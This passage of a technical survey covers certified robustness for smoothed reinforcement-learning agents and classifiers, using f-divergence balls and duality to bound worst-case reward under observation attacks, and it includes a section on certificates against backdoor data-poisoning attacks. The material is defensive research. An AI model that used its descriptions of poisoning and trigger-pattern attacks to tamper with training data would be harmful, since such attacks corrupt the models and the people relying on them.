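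Because of this difference, the relaxation's bound can exceed the true worst case for every M. For the loss x₁x₂², with P̂ concentrated at zero and squared distance as the cost, the true worst case is ρ^(3/2), but every relaxation gives an infinite bound. This happens because the relaxed sets allow a tiny probability of an extremely distant P, and the loss grows faster than the transport cost. The ordinary ball's bound is also infinite here, and Kharitenko and colleagues leave open whether a gap can occur when that bound is finite.

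The relaxed bound can exceed the true worst case, as a simple example shows. Suppose two components each work (0) or fail (1), and the loss is 1 if both fail. Under P̂, components never fail. Take the distance between 0 and 1 as the cost, and set ρ = 0.1. Each component then fails with probability at most 0.1, independently of the other, so the true worst-case expected loss is 0.01. The relaxation also allows a mixture in which all components fail together 10% of the time and none fail otherwise. Its average distance from P̂ is 0.1, so it is in the relaxed set for every M, and the relaxed bound stays at 0.1.

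The gap disappears if, for every such mixture, some single distribution inside the ball gives at least as high an expected loss. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that this holds when the loss is concave in the draws, the transport cost is convex, and some continuity and growth conditions are met. They also give a different condition, which makes the expected loss concave as a function of P. The loss −x₁x₂ satisfies this condition although it is not concave in the draws. Neither condition implies the other, and the full class of losses without a gap is unknown. Decisions based on the relaxations approach the optimal ones if the loss is also convex in the decision, the set of possible decisions is convex and bounded, and further technical conditions hold.

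They tested the method on small artificial problems. One had two draws, and its loss was the smaller of 2x₁ + 5x₂ and −5x₁ + 2x₂. The estimate P̂ put probability 0.25 on −1 and 0.75 on 1, and the radius of 0.2 was just large enough to include the true distribution, which was about 0.19 away. The bound fell steadily as M increased and had levelled off by M = 50, well below the bound from the ordinary ball. In another test, the method chose a decision between −3 and 3. The worst-case loss of the chosen decision also converged, but unevenly, so a larger M did not always give a better decision.

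If P̂ has n possible values, the number of variables and constraints grows roughly as M^(N+n). Doubling M makes the program about 16 times as large in the test with two draws and two values, and would make it about a million times as large with ten draws and ten values.

The method also depends on being able to reorder the draws, which is not possible for the steps of an episode. What the agent observes at step 5 depends on its actions at steps 1 to 4, so a trajectory distribution is not a product of identical factors. Approximating the hull of D would need some other structure in place of this symmetry.

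## Replacing the perturbed set with a divergence ball

If a set B contains D, the lowest expected reward over B is at most the lowest over D, because a search over B covers every distribution in D. The minimum over B is therefore a certified lower bound on the expected reward under any distribution in D, and B is called an outer relaxation of D.

Any set B that contains D gives a valid certificate, but a useful B has to stay reasonably close to D. If B were the set of all trajectory distributions, the certificate would be only the lowest reward any episode could earn. B should also be convex, so that the minimum over it is easier to compute. Mu and colleagues, and later Li and colleagues, use a divergence ball, the set of all trajectory distributions whose f-divergence from the reference distribution p is at most a radius ρ. The ball is convex for every ρ, and it contains D if ρ is large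 enough. Duality then reduces the search over the ball to an optimisation over two scalar variables, as the next section explains.

### f-divergences

An f-divergence measures how far a distribution q is from p through the ratio of their densities. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, it is

D_f(q‖p) = E_p[f(q(τ)/p(τ))].

If q equals p, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, because the ratio averages 1 under p, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, here f(1) = 0. This argument assumes that every trajectory possible under q is also possible under p. If some are not, the definition adds their total probability under q times the slope f approaches for very large ratios.

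The choice of f determines which differences between q and p the divergence penalises most. The function u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large ratios more heavily. The function ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p assign to the same event.

The hockey-stick divergence uses f(u) = max(u − θ, 0) − max(1 − θ, 0) for a chosen θ ≥ 0. The graph of f is flat up to θ and then rises in a straight line, like a hockey stick. The divergence equals the largest value of q(A) − θp(A) over all events A, minus max(1 − θ, 0). At θ = 1 it is the total variation distance.

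### Why the ball is convex

Suppose q₁ and q₂ are both in the ball. The density ratio of their mixture is the same mixture of their two ratios. Since f is convex, its value at the mixed ratio is at most the mixture of its values at the two ratios. Averaging under p gives

D_f(λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂ ‖ p) ≤ λD_f(q₁‖p) + (1 − λ)D_f(q₂‖p) ≤ ρ,

so the mixture is in the ball too.

A mixture of two attacks can be much closer to p than either attack alone. For example, shifting a single Gaussian observation up or down by σ/2 gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.284 from p. An even mixture of the two shifted distributions has a divergence of only 0.031, because the shifts largely cancel, so it lies deep inside any ball around p that contains both.

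One can also require several divergences to be small at once. The resulting set is an intersection of balls, which is still convex. If each ball contains D, so does the intersection, and the minimum over the intersection is at least as high as the minimum over any single ball.

### Why the reference distribution is at the centre

Each episode of running the smoothed policy without an attacker gives one sample from p. These samples are enough for the calculation because the dual problem depends on p only through averages, so there is no need to know the transition probabilities or look inside the neural network.

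These unknowns also drop out of the radius. The densities q and p have the same transition terms and the same policy terms, which cancel in the ratio:

q(τ)/p(τ) = ∏ N(o_t; s_t + δ_t, σ²I) / N(o_t; s_t, σ²I).

Only the observation terms remain, and the defender knows them exactly because it chose the noise. The defender can therefore bound the divergence without an explicit model of the environment's dynamics.

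The ball is centred on p, not on the sampled episodes, so it is not limited to distributions over the sampled points. The sample serves only to estimate averages under p, and a confidence margin covers the estimation error.

### The framework for classifiers

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trace the history of the method, which comes from research on classifiers. The first certificates for smoothed classifiers relied on differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomised computation can reveal about one person's data. They were valid but loose, and later ones based on Rényi divergences were tighter. Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible certificates for Gaussian noise by treating certification as hypothesis testing. But their approach needs a new derivation for each kind of noise and attack, and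 becomes impractical when the density ratio is complicated.

In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) turned certification into a convex optimisation problem with the same form for every noise distribution. Their method needs only the model's outputs, and they tested it on image and audio classification.

They describe the property to certify with a bounded function ψ of the random input, called a specification. Certifying ψ means proving that E_q[ψ] ≥ 0 for every q in the perturbed set. For a classifier, ψ could be 1 when the model gives the correct label, −1 when it gives a particular wrong label, and 0 otherwise. If E_q[ψ] ≥ 0, the correct label remains at least as likely as the wrong one. For an agent with reward J, setting ψ = J − c makes the condition equivalent to an expected reward of at least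 c. Mu and colleagues could therefore extend the framework to reinforcement learning by replacing the noisy image with a noisy trajectory.

The first main theorem, as Rose and Oprea restate it, replaces the perturbed set with all distributions q that satisfy a list of constraints D_{f_i}(q‖p) ≤ ρ_i. It gives a maximisation problem with one multiplier for each constraint and one for total probability. The optimal value is non-negative exactly when E_q[ψ] ≥ 0 for every q in the larger set. The theorem uses the whole distribution of ψ under p.

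Another theorem covers the case where the defender knows only a lower bound on the probability that ψ = 1 and an upper bound on the probability that ψ = −1. The defender then needs to search over only three numbers, the probabilities that ψ equals 1, −1 and 0. This works because merging outcomes into groups never increases an f-divergence (the data-processing inequality). Grouping outcomes by the value of ψ therefore gives, for any q in the ball, group probabilities whose divergence from those of p is at most ρ. Conversely, rescaling p within each group to match any such group probabilities gives a member of the ball.

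### The radius for Gaussian noise

The radius must be at least the largest divergence from p that any attack within the budget can cause. If it is smaller, the ball may leave out some attacks, so the minimum over the ball is no longer a certificate. A larger radius keeps the certificate valid but weakens it.

Mu et al. and Li et al. both calculate the radius as if the attacker used the whole budget on the first observation. Every other term in the ratio then cancels, so the divergence between the two trajectory distributions equals the divergence between two Gaussians with different means. Attacks spread over several steps need a further argument, which comes in a later section.

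Let m = ‖δ‖₂/σ be the length of the shift in units of the noise's standard deviation. Let z be the observation error in the direction of the shift, in the same units. Without an attack, z has a standard normal distribution. Under attack its mean is m, and the density ratio is

q/p = exp(mz − m²/2).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(q/p) under q. Since z has mean m under q, this divergence equals m² − m²/2 = m²/2. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (q/p)² under p, minus 1. The average of exp(2mz) under p is exp(2m²), so this divergence equals exp(2m² − m²) − 1 = exp(m²) − 1.

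For the hockey-stick divergence, the event A that maximises q(A) − θp(A) consists of all outcomes where the ratio exceeds θ, which means z > m/2 + (log θ)/m. Its probability is Φ(m/2 − (log θ)/m) under attack and Φ(−m/2 − (log θ)/m) without one, which gives the formula in the table. Setting θ = 1 gives the total variation distance.

| Divergence | Value for a shift of m | m = 0.5 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
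| Kullback–Leibler | m²/2 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Chi-squared | exp(m²) − 1 | 0.284 | 1.718 |
| Total variation | 2Φ(m/2) − 1 | 0.197 | 0.383 |
| Hockey-stick | Φ(m/2 − (log θ)/m) − θΦ(−m/2 − (log θ)/m) − max(1 − θ, 0) | 0.026 (θ = 2) | 0.191 (θ = 2) |

All four values grow with m, so the largest allowed shift determines the radius. In the running example the largest m is 0.5, which gives a total variation radius of 0.197. No event's probability can change by more than the total variation distance, so an agent that wins 90% of games without an attack wins at least 70.3% under any attack. This certificate is valid but lower than the 78.3% that Kumar and colleagues proved.

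One distribution in the ball attains 70.3% by making every winning episode 22% less likely and every losing episode about three times as likely. No attack on a single observation produces it, because under an attack the density ratio varies smoothly with z instead of taking just two values. The certificate is too low because the ball contains distributions like this one. How far too low it is depends on the divergence, as a later section shows.

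### Budgets in other norms

The formulas depend on the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, but the budget may limit a different norm. For p between 1 and 2, ε also bounds ‖δ‖₂, because ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The two norms are equal when the attacker changes a single coordinate, so the largest possible m is exactly ε/σ.

For p above 2, the attacker can achieve a greater length by spreading the changes out. If n is the number of coordinates the attacker may change, Hölder's inequality gives

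‖δ‖₂ ≤ n^(1/2 − 1/p) ε,

with equality when all the changes have the same size. As p grows, the norm approaches the size of the largest single change, and the factor approaches √n.

This makes little difference for an observation with four coordinates, as in CartPole, where the factor is at most 2. For a grey-scale image of 84 × 84 pixels, the factor can reach 84. An attacker who may change every pixel by at most 0.01σ can cause a shift of m = 0.84, which gives a total variation radius of 0.33.

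### Whether the norm dictates the divergence

Li and colleagues write that the norm guides the choice of divergence. Like Mu and colleagues, they use total variation for l₁ budgets and the hockey-stick divergence for l₂ budgets. Mu and colleagues also consider attackers who can replace a limited number of the agent's actions, which is an l₀ budget. For these attacks they use a Rényi divergence, which is a logarithmic function of an f-divergence.

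With Gaussian noise, the norm of the attack budget does not restrict the choice of divergence, because every f-divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I depends on the attack only through ‖δ‖₂/σ. In their proof for l₁ budgets, Li and colleagues calculate the total variation distance from ‖δ‖₂ and then use ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁. Their total variation radius is therefore also valid for l₂ budgets, and the hockey-stick radius is also valid for l₁ budgets.

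l₁ and l₂ budgets of the same size therefore give the same ball for any given divergence, and so the same certificate apart from sampling error. If a paper reports a lower certificate for the l₁ budget, the difference comes from the divergence rather than the norm. An l₁ attacker is never stronger than an l₂ attacker with the same ε, because every attack within the l₁ budget is also within the l₂ budget.

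For attacks on actions, the defender replaces actions at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. A Rényi divergence is convenient here because the divergences of the separate steps add up when the random choices are independent. The hockey-stick divergence is an alternative. Rose and Oprea derive a formula for it under this kind of noise and note that it can give tighter certificates.

The norm has more influence on the choice of noise. Laplace noise, for example, has a density that falls off with the l₁ distance from its centre. Rose and Oprea prove that under an l₁ budget, the worst shift for this noise puts the whole budget into one coordinate, whichever f-divergence is used. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, the worst shift moves every coordinate by the maximum. For norms in between, no single shift is worst for all f-divergences, so Rose and Oprea use an upper bound.

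### Errors in two published radii

The radius should be zero when the budget ε is zero, but Mu and colleagues print the total variation radius as 2Φ(ε/(2σ²) − 1), which is 0.317 at ε = 0. In the running example, this radius would lower the certificate from 0.9 to 0.583 even with no attack. The correct formula is 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

For σ up to 1, the printed radius is always too large, so its certificates are valid but lower than necessary. For larger σ, it can be too small. With σ = 10 and ε = 40, it is 0.42, while the correct value is 0.95. Li and colleagues prove the correct formula, 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

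Their hockey-stick radius contains a different error. The correct formula has the term (log θ)/m, which equals σ(log θ)/ε when the attacker uses the whole budget, but they print (log θ)/(2ε). This makes the radius too small unless σ = 1/2 or θ = 1. The divergence is the largest value of q(A) − θp(A) over all events A, less max(1 − θ, 0), but the printed formula evaluates this expression at an event with the wrong cut-off.

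Li and colleagues used σ = 0.2 in their CartPole experiments. For this σ, with ε = 0.1 and θ = 2, the printed formula gives a radius of about 0.0004 instead of 0.026. A ball this small leaves out attacks within the budget, so the minimum over it would not be a certificate. Their experiments on when to replace a machine used σ = 0.5, for which the printed formula is correct. Both errors may be misprints that did not affect the computations.

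### Why the method needs noise

Without smoothing noise, the agent observes exactly s_t, or exactly s_t + δ_t under attack. Any nonzero δ_t, however small, produces an observation that never occurs without an attack. The total variation distance is then 1, its highest possible value, and the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences are infinite. A ball large enough to include such an attack contains every trajectory distribution, so the minimum expected reward over the ball is the lowest reward any episode could earn.

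Leaving the observations out of the trajectory and comparing only states and actions does not always avoid this problem. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot increase the divergence, but the divergence then depends on how differently the policy acts at s_t and s_t + δ_t. If the policy is deterministic and the attack changes its action, the two distributions again have no overlap. With noise, the defender can calculate a radius that holds for every policy.

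Some divergences also require unbounded noise. Suppose the noise is uniform between −γ and γ, and the attacker shifts an observation by γ/2. A quarter of the shifted distribution lies outside the original range, so the total variation distance is 0.25. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences are infinite, because the original distribution p assigns zero probability to the region containing that quarter. Gaussian noise gives every region some probability and keeps all the divergences in the table finite.

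### Mixtures with too many parts to list

The same approach can protect a model against tampering with its training data. As AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) points out, the theory of smoothing applies to any function, so the function can be the whole process of training a classifier and applying it to a test image, with the training set as part of its input.

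Rose and Oprea study attackers who change a limited number of training examples, each by a limited amount. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also changes the test image, for instance by adding a small pattern that triggers a mistake. The defender draws k of the n training examples at random, with replacement, adds noise to them and trains a classifier on the result. The defender repeats this thousands of times and then lets the classifiers vote.

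The random training set is a mixture with one part for every possible draw, or nᵏ parts in total. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so for k = 100 there are about 10⁴⁷⁸ parts. Computing the density ratio directly would mean summing over all of them. Rose and Oprea instead use the joint convexity of f-divergences. If two mixtures have the same weights λ_i, then

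D_f(Σ λ_i q_i ‖ Σ λ_i p_i) ≤ Σ λ_i D_f(q_i‖p_i).

The attack does not affect which examples the defender draws, so each draw has the same weight with and without the attack. Rose and Oprea compare the two versions of each draw. If a draw contains s changed examples, each shifted by at most ε, the total shift has length at most ε√s. With Gaussian noise, the divergence for this draw is therefore at most the value in the table for m = ε√s/σ. All draws with the same s share this bound, so the sum has only k + 1 terms. Each term's weight is the binomial probability of drawing exactly s changed examples.

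In one of their MNIST experiments, k was 100 and σ was 0.5. If the attacker changes 1% of the training images, each by an l₂ distance of at most 1, a draw contains one changed image on average, and 37% of draws contain none. The total variation radius is then 0.48. Without noise it would be 0.63, because every draw with at least one changed image would count in full.

An attack can reduce the winning label's share of the vote by at most ρ and raise a rival's share by at most ρ, so the label is safe if its lead exceeds 2ρ. Without noise, the lead would have to exceed 1.27, which is impossible, but a lead of 0.97 is enough with noise.

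If the attacker may change each image by up to 2, the radius rises to 0.62, so the noise hardly helps. In the MNIST experiments too, the certificates were much better when changes were limited to 1 than when they were unlimited, but barely better when the limit was 2.

The bound from joint convexity can overstate the divergence. Rose and Oprea show that the error equals the amount by which the divergence would increase if the defender's draw of examples were revealed. The error is zero if the noisy training set already reveals the draw, as it does when the defender adds no noise and all the original and changed examples are distinct. In that case, the method exactly reproduces an earlier certificate for random draws.

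They measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under any attack within the limits. For backdoor attacks on a classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was still above 45% when the attacker could change 2% of the training images. The attacker could change each of those images and the test image by an l₂ distance of up to 1. An earlier method called RAB, which adds noise to the full training set without sampling from it, certified nothing useful when the attacker could change more than 0.5% of the training images.

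The difference comes mainly from the random draws. The training set for this task has 13,007 images, so changing 2% of them alters about 260. RAB keeps all the changed images, and their combined shift can be √260 (about 16) times that of a single image. A random draw of 100 images contains only about two changed images on average. Adding label noise to the random draws improved results only in tasks with two classes.

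The method requires a lot of computation. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 classifiers for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. They estimate the vote shares from these classifiers, so the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

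## How duality reduces the problem to two numbers

The divergence ball is convex, but specifying a distribution in it still takes infinitely many numbers. Lagrangian duality, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints, replaces the search over the ball with a maximisation over two numbers. Under mild conditions, the maximum equals the lowest expected reward of any distribution in the ball. Computing it requires only the ball's radius and the distribution of episode rewards when nobody attacks.

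### Deriving the dual problem

Let z(τ) = q(τ)/p(τ) be the density ratio, so that q = zp. If z(τ) is 2, the trajectory τ is twice as likely under q as under p. An average under q is an average under p with weights z, so the problem becomes

minimise E_p[zJ] subject to E_p[f(z)] ≤ ρ, E_p[z] = 1 and z ≥ 0.

The first constraint keeps q in the ball, and the second makes its total probability 1. Attach a multiplier ν > 0 to the first and a multiplier η, which can have either sign, to the second. This gives the Lagrangian

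L = E_p[zJ] + ν(E_p[f(z)] − ρ) + η(1 − E_p[z]) = η − νρ + E_p[zJ − ηz + νf(z)].

Duality replaces the constraints with a penalty of ν per unit of divergence above ρ and a penalty of η per unit of missing probability, so z can be any non-negative function.

The weight of a trajectory now appears only in that trajectory's own term, so we can minimise L one trajectory at a time. For a trajectory with reward J, the task is to find the number u ≥ 0 that minimises νf(u) − (η − J)u. The answer involves the convex conjugate of f, which is

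f*(y) = max over u ≥ 0 of [uy − f(u)].

Dividing by ν and setting y = (η − J)/ν shows that the smallest value of the term is −νf*((η − J)/ν). Averaging over trajectories gives the minimum of L,

g(ν, η) = η − νρ − ν E_p[f*((η − J)/ν)].

The dual problem is to maximise g over ν > 0 and η. Since g is jointly concave in ν and η, any local maximum is also global.

### Why the trajectories drop out

g depends on a trajectory only through its reward J, so two trajectories with the same reward give the same one-number problem and receive the same weight, even if their states and actions differ. The dual therefore needs only the distribution of J under p, and a histogram of J from unattacked episodes approximates it. If the radius and the distribution of J are the same, a policy that balances a pole using four numbers gets the same certificate as one that plays a video game from camera frames.

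This simplification works only because the ball has just two constraints, each an average over trajectories. The original set D has infinitely many constraints, and each would need its own multiplier.

### Valid bounds and exact bounds

Every choice of ν and η gives a valid lower bound, a property known as weak duality. By the definition of the conjugate, uy ≤ f(u) + f*(y) for any u ≥ 0 and any y. Setting u = z(τ) and y = (η − J)/ν and averaging under p gives

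(η − E_q[J])/ν ≤ D_f(q‖p) + E_p[f*((η − J)/ν)].

If q is in the ball, the divergence is at most ρ, and rearranging gives E_q[J] ≥ g(ν, η). An optimiser that stops early therefore produces a weaker but still valid certificate, as long as the expectation in g is correct.

Strong duality means that the best pair gives the exact minimum over the ball. Kuhn and colleagues prove it under three conditions, written here for rewards instead of losses:

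- The expected reward without an attack is not infinite, which always holds if rewards are bounded and episodes have finite length.
- The radius ρ is above zero.
- The function f is continuous at 1, which is true of all the divergences in the previous section.

To see why the second condition matters, let v(r) be the lowest expected reward in a ball of radius r. This function is convex, because mixing the worst cases for two radii gives a distribution that lies in the ball of the averaged radius and has the averaged reward. For fixed ν and η, the dual objective is a line in r with slope −ν. By weak duality, every such line lies on or below v. A convex curve has a line touching it from below at every interior point of its domain, and the line that touches v at r = ρ gives the exact minimum. At the end of the domain, r = 0, the curve can be vertical, and then no line with a finite slope touches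 it there.

The continuity condition is needed because Kuhn and colleagues vary the total probability as well as the radius. Scaling p by 1.01 must add only a little divergence, or the point of interest could lie on the edge of the domain in that direction.

At the optimum, −ν is the slope of the curve, so ν is the rate at which the certificate falls as the radius grows.

### The worst case as a reweighting

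The weight that minimises the Lagrangian is the u that attains the maximum in the conjugate. Where f* is smooth, this weight is the slope of f* at (η − J)/ν. Because f* is convex, the slope never decreases as the reward J falls. The worst-case distribution is therefore the ordinary distribution of trajectories with more weight on low-reward trajectories.

The divergence determines how the weight varies with the reward. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the weight falls exponentially as J rises. For the chi-squared divergence, it falls linearly until it reaches zero. For total variation, it is a step function, as shown below.

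Trajectories with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the worst case changes how often the agent loses but not the mix of ways it loses. For example, if the serve in a game of Pong is random and the agent usually loses after a low serve, the reweighting makes low serves more common, even though an attacker who only alters observations cannot influence the serve. In general, the worst-case distribution does not have the true transition probabilities, so it lies outside D.

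### The Kullback–Leibler dual

For f(u) = u log u, the maximum in the conjugate is at u = exp(y − 1), which gives f*(y) = exp(y − 1). For a fixed ν, setting the derivative of g with respect to η to zero gives

η = ν − ν log E_p[exp(−J/ν)].

Substituting this into g leaves a problem in ν alone:

maximise −νρ − ν log E_p[exp(−J/ν)] over ν > 0.

The formula for a fixed ν has a long history. Kuhn and colleagues credit Donsker and Varadhan (1983) with the identity

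KL(q‖p) = sup over bounded functions h of {E_q[h] − log E_p[exp(h)]}.

Choosing h = −J/ν and rearranging gives the KL bound immediately. Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, have a version for general f, which Mu and colleagues adapt to trajectories:

min over q of {E_q[J] + D_f(q‖p)} = max over η of {η − E_p[f*(η − J)]}.

Duality replaces the constraint on the divergence with a penalty. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013) proved the duality result for balls around discrete reference distributions, and Shapiro (2017) extended it to general ones using infinite-dimensional analysis. Kuhn and colleagues also proved it for general reference distributions, but they needed only finite-dimensional convex analysis because their value function depends on just two numbers, the total probability and the radius.

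In the running example, the agent wins with probability 0.9 and the KL radius is 0.125. The objective is

−0.125ν − ν log(0.9 exp(−1/ν) + 0.1),

and it has these values:

| ν | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.805 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the probability of winning | 0.506 | 0.690 | 0.722 | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.388 |

All six numbers are certificates, and the best is 0.722, at ν ≈ 0.805. Changing this ν by a quarter in either direction lowers the bound by less than 0.012. The search for ν also has a known upper limit. Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same dual for a different problem, in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities. For values between 0 and H, they restrict the multiplier to the interval from 0 to H/ρ. Larger multipliers cannot improve the bound,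 because it is at most H − νρ, which is negative when ν > H/ρ, and 0 is already a valid bound. In the example, the interval ends at ν = 8.

With only two possible rewards, we can check the answer without duality. The worst case gives all winning trajectories one weight and all losing trajectories another, so its only unknown is the new probability of winning, w. The distribution is in the ball if

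w log(w/0.9) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/0.1) ≤ 0.125.

At w = 0.722 the two terms are −0.159 and 0.284, which sum to 0.125. A lower w would make the sum exceed the radius, so 0.722 is the exact minimum over the ball. It is still below the 0.783 that Kumar and colleagues proved.

The multipliers give the same worst case. With ν = 0.805, the weight exp(−J/ν)/E_p[exp(−J/ν)] is 0.80 for a win and 2.78 for a loss, so the probability of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 and the probability of losing rises from 0.1 to 0.28. ν is also the rate at which the certificate falls as the radius ρ grows. Raising ρ by 0.01 should therefore lower the certificate by about 0.008, which agrees with the exact minimum of 0.714 at ρ = 0.135.

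If ρ is zero, the ball contains only p, so the worst case is 0.9. The bound approaches 0.9 as ν grows but never reaches it, so no value of ν is best. Once ρ reaches log 10, or about 2.30, the ball contains the distribution that puts all its probability on losing trajectories, so the agent's guaranteed probability of winning is zero.

The minimum also has a closed form when J is normally distributed under p, with mean μ and standard deviation s. It is μ − s√(2ρ), a special case of a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Hu and Hong (2013). The worst-case distribution of J is also normal, with a lower mean and the same variance. In an earlier example, the score was a reading of a quantity whose true value is 10, with σ = 2 and ε = 1. The KL radius is 0.125, so the certificate is 10 − 2 × 0.5 = 9. An attacker who lowers the reading by 1 brings the mean score to exactly 9, so the relaxation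 is tight in this case.

### The published formulas and exponential utility

Mu and colleagues write the dual with a different second variable. Substituting η = ν(η′ + ρ) into g gives

ν(η′ − E_p[f*(η′ + ρ − J/ν)]),

which is their objective. The substitution doesn't affect the maximum, because for any fixed ν there is exactly one η′ for each η. In their printed formula the radius appears as ε, the letter they also use for the attack budget, so anyone implementing it must take care to insert the radius.

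Li and colleagues use the same form for an agent that dislikes risk. As explained earlier, its exponential utility, (1/β) log E_q[exp(βJ)] with β < 0, is lowest where E_q[exp(βJ)] is highest. Li and colleagues therefore put −exp(βJ) in place of J, which turns the dual objective into

ν(η′ − E_p[f*(η′ + ρ + exp(βJ)/ν)]).

If v is the maximum, then E_q[exp(βJ)] ≤ −v for every q in the ball, so the certified utility is (1/β) log(−v).

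In the running example with β = −1, the expectation of exp(−J) without an attack is 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 = 0.431, so the utility is 0.841. Since there are only two possible rewards, the worst distribution in the KL ball is the same as before, with a winning probability of 0.722. Under this distribution, the expectation rises to 0.544, so the certified utility is 0.610.

Exponential utility also appears in the KL dual for ordinary expected reward. With β = −1/ν, the term −ν log E_p[exp(−J/ν)] is the exponential utility of the unattacked agent. The KL bound therefore states that, for every q in the ball and every β < 0,

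E_q[J] ≥ (1/β) log E_p[exp(βJ)] − ρ/|β|.

With β = −1 this gives 0.841 − 0.125 = 0.716, the value in the table for ν = 1. So an agent trained with smoothing noise to maximise exponential utility also maximises a certificate for its expected reward under attack, with ν fixed at 1/|β|. Kuhn and colleagues point to a similar connection in risk-sensitive control theory, where a fictitious adversary can change the noise distribution freely but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence.

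### Total variation and the smallest possible reward

For total variation, f(u) = ½|u − 1|. Its graph rises with slope ½ to the right of 1, so if y is above ½, uy − f(u) grows without limit as u does. The conjugate is therefore

f*(y) = max(y, −½) if y ≤ ½, and infinity otherwise.

An infinite conjugate makes g minus infinity, which is useless as a bound. To avoid this, (η − J)/ν must be at most ½ for every trajectory, including those with the smallest possible reward, J_min. The total variation dual is thus

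maximise η − νρ − E_p[max(η − J, −ν/2)] subject to η ≤ J_min + ν/2.

The constraint is necessary because the total variation penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of probability added to a trajectory, however rare the trajectory is under p. If η were above J_min + ν/2, putting more and more weight on the worst trajectories would lower the Lagrangian without limit. Under the KL divergence, each further increase in a trajectory's weight adds a larger penalty than the last, so no such constraint arises. Without the constraint, the total variation dual would give 0.9 in the running example, which is the reward with no attack.

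The objective never decreases as η rises, so the best η is the largest allowed. Substituting it leaves one number:

maximise J_min + (1 − ρ)ν − E_p[max(J_min + ν − J, 0)] over ν ≥ 0.

Xu and colleagues use an equivalent one-variable form. With J_min = 0 and ρ = 0.197, the best ν in the running example is 1, and the bound is 0.803 − 0.1 = 0.703, which matches the direct calculation in the previous section.

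The solution has a simple description. Sort the episodes by reward, discard the best share ρ of them, and replace these with episodes that earn J_min. The worst-case expected reward is

ρ J_min + (1 − ρ) × (the average reward of the remaining episodes).

Finance calls an average over the worst share of outcomes the conditional value-at-risk, and Kuhn and colleagues state the result in those terms.

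The dependence on J_min can make the total variation certificate very weak. Suppose the agent in the running example also has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that earns −10. The total variation ball contains distributions that crash almost 20% of the time, so its certificate drops from 0.703 to −1.27. The KL certificate drops only from 0.722 to 0.693. No attack within the budget can raise the chance of a crash above about 1 in 95,000, by the formula of Kumar and colleagues.

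A lower bound on J_min can safely replace it, because a lower value only tightens the constraint. If the reward at each step has a known minimum, the discounted sum of these minimums is such a bound. The lowest reward in a sample of episodes is not a safe replacement, because the sample may well contain no crash and so overestimate J_min.

The hockey-stick dual has a similar constraint. Its conjugate is θ max(y, 0) + max(1 − θ, 0) for y ≤ 1 and infinite above that, so the problem is to

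maximise η − νρ − θE_p[max(η − J, 0)] − ν max(1 − θ, 0) subject to η ≤ J_min + ν.

### Trajectories that never occur without an attack

Writing q = zp assumes that q puts no probability where p has none. For the KL and chi-squared divergences, this assumption excludes nothing from the ball, since any other q has infinite divergence. Total variation and the hockey-stick divergence stay finite for such q, so their balls also contain distributions that put some probability on trajectories that are impossible under p.

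Kuhn and colleagues treat both versions of the ball. In the larger ball, q can give positive probability to trajectories that have zero probability under p, so J_min must be the smallest reward of any trajectory in the whole space. In the smaller ball, q cannot do this, so J_min is the smallest reward possible under p, ignoring events of probability zero. If the crash worth −10 had probability zero instead of one in a million, the total variation certificate would be −1.27 for the larger ball and 0.703 for the smaller one.

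The smaller ball is enough for certification because it still contains D. Gaussian noise can produce any observation with or without an attack, so an event with probability zero under p also has probability zero under every attack. However, the smaller ball may contain no worst-case distribution. If J varies continuously, the probability of earning exactly J_min is zero, and distributions in the ball can approach the minimum but not reach it. The dual then gives the limiting value, which is still a valid certificate.

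## Attacks spread over a whole episode

The radii in the last two sections assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation. In Pong, it would make more sense for the attacker to wait until the ball nears the paddle, and to choose the size of the perturbation after seeing how the agent has played. The ball of distributions must also contain those that these attacks cause, or the minimum over it is not a certificate.

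### How a reactive attack differs from a fixed one

If the attacker fixes every change in advance, the timing of the changes does not affect the divergence. The observation errors are independent Gaussians, so together they form one long Gaussian vector with mean δ. Every f-divergence from p then depends only on ‖δ‖₂, so ten small shifts give the same divergence as one large shift with the same ‖δ‖₂.

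A reactive attacker can make the errors at different steps depend on one another. Suppose the attacker leaves the first observation alone, then shifts the second up by ε if the first error was positive and down by ε if it was negative. With ε = σ/2, the two errors have a correlation of 0.36, even though the noise is fresh at each step. The attacker doesn't need to see the noise, because the agent's actions can reveal roughly what the agent observed. Kumar and colleagues use a similar two-step example to show why the certificate of Cohen and colleagues, which compares two Gaussians of the same shape, does not extend to reinforcement learning.

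### The first-step assumption

Mu and colleagues concentrate the budget on the first step "to simplify the analysis", and Li and colleagues follow them. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), smoothing certificates in reinforcement learning typically assume a specially structured attacker.

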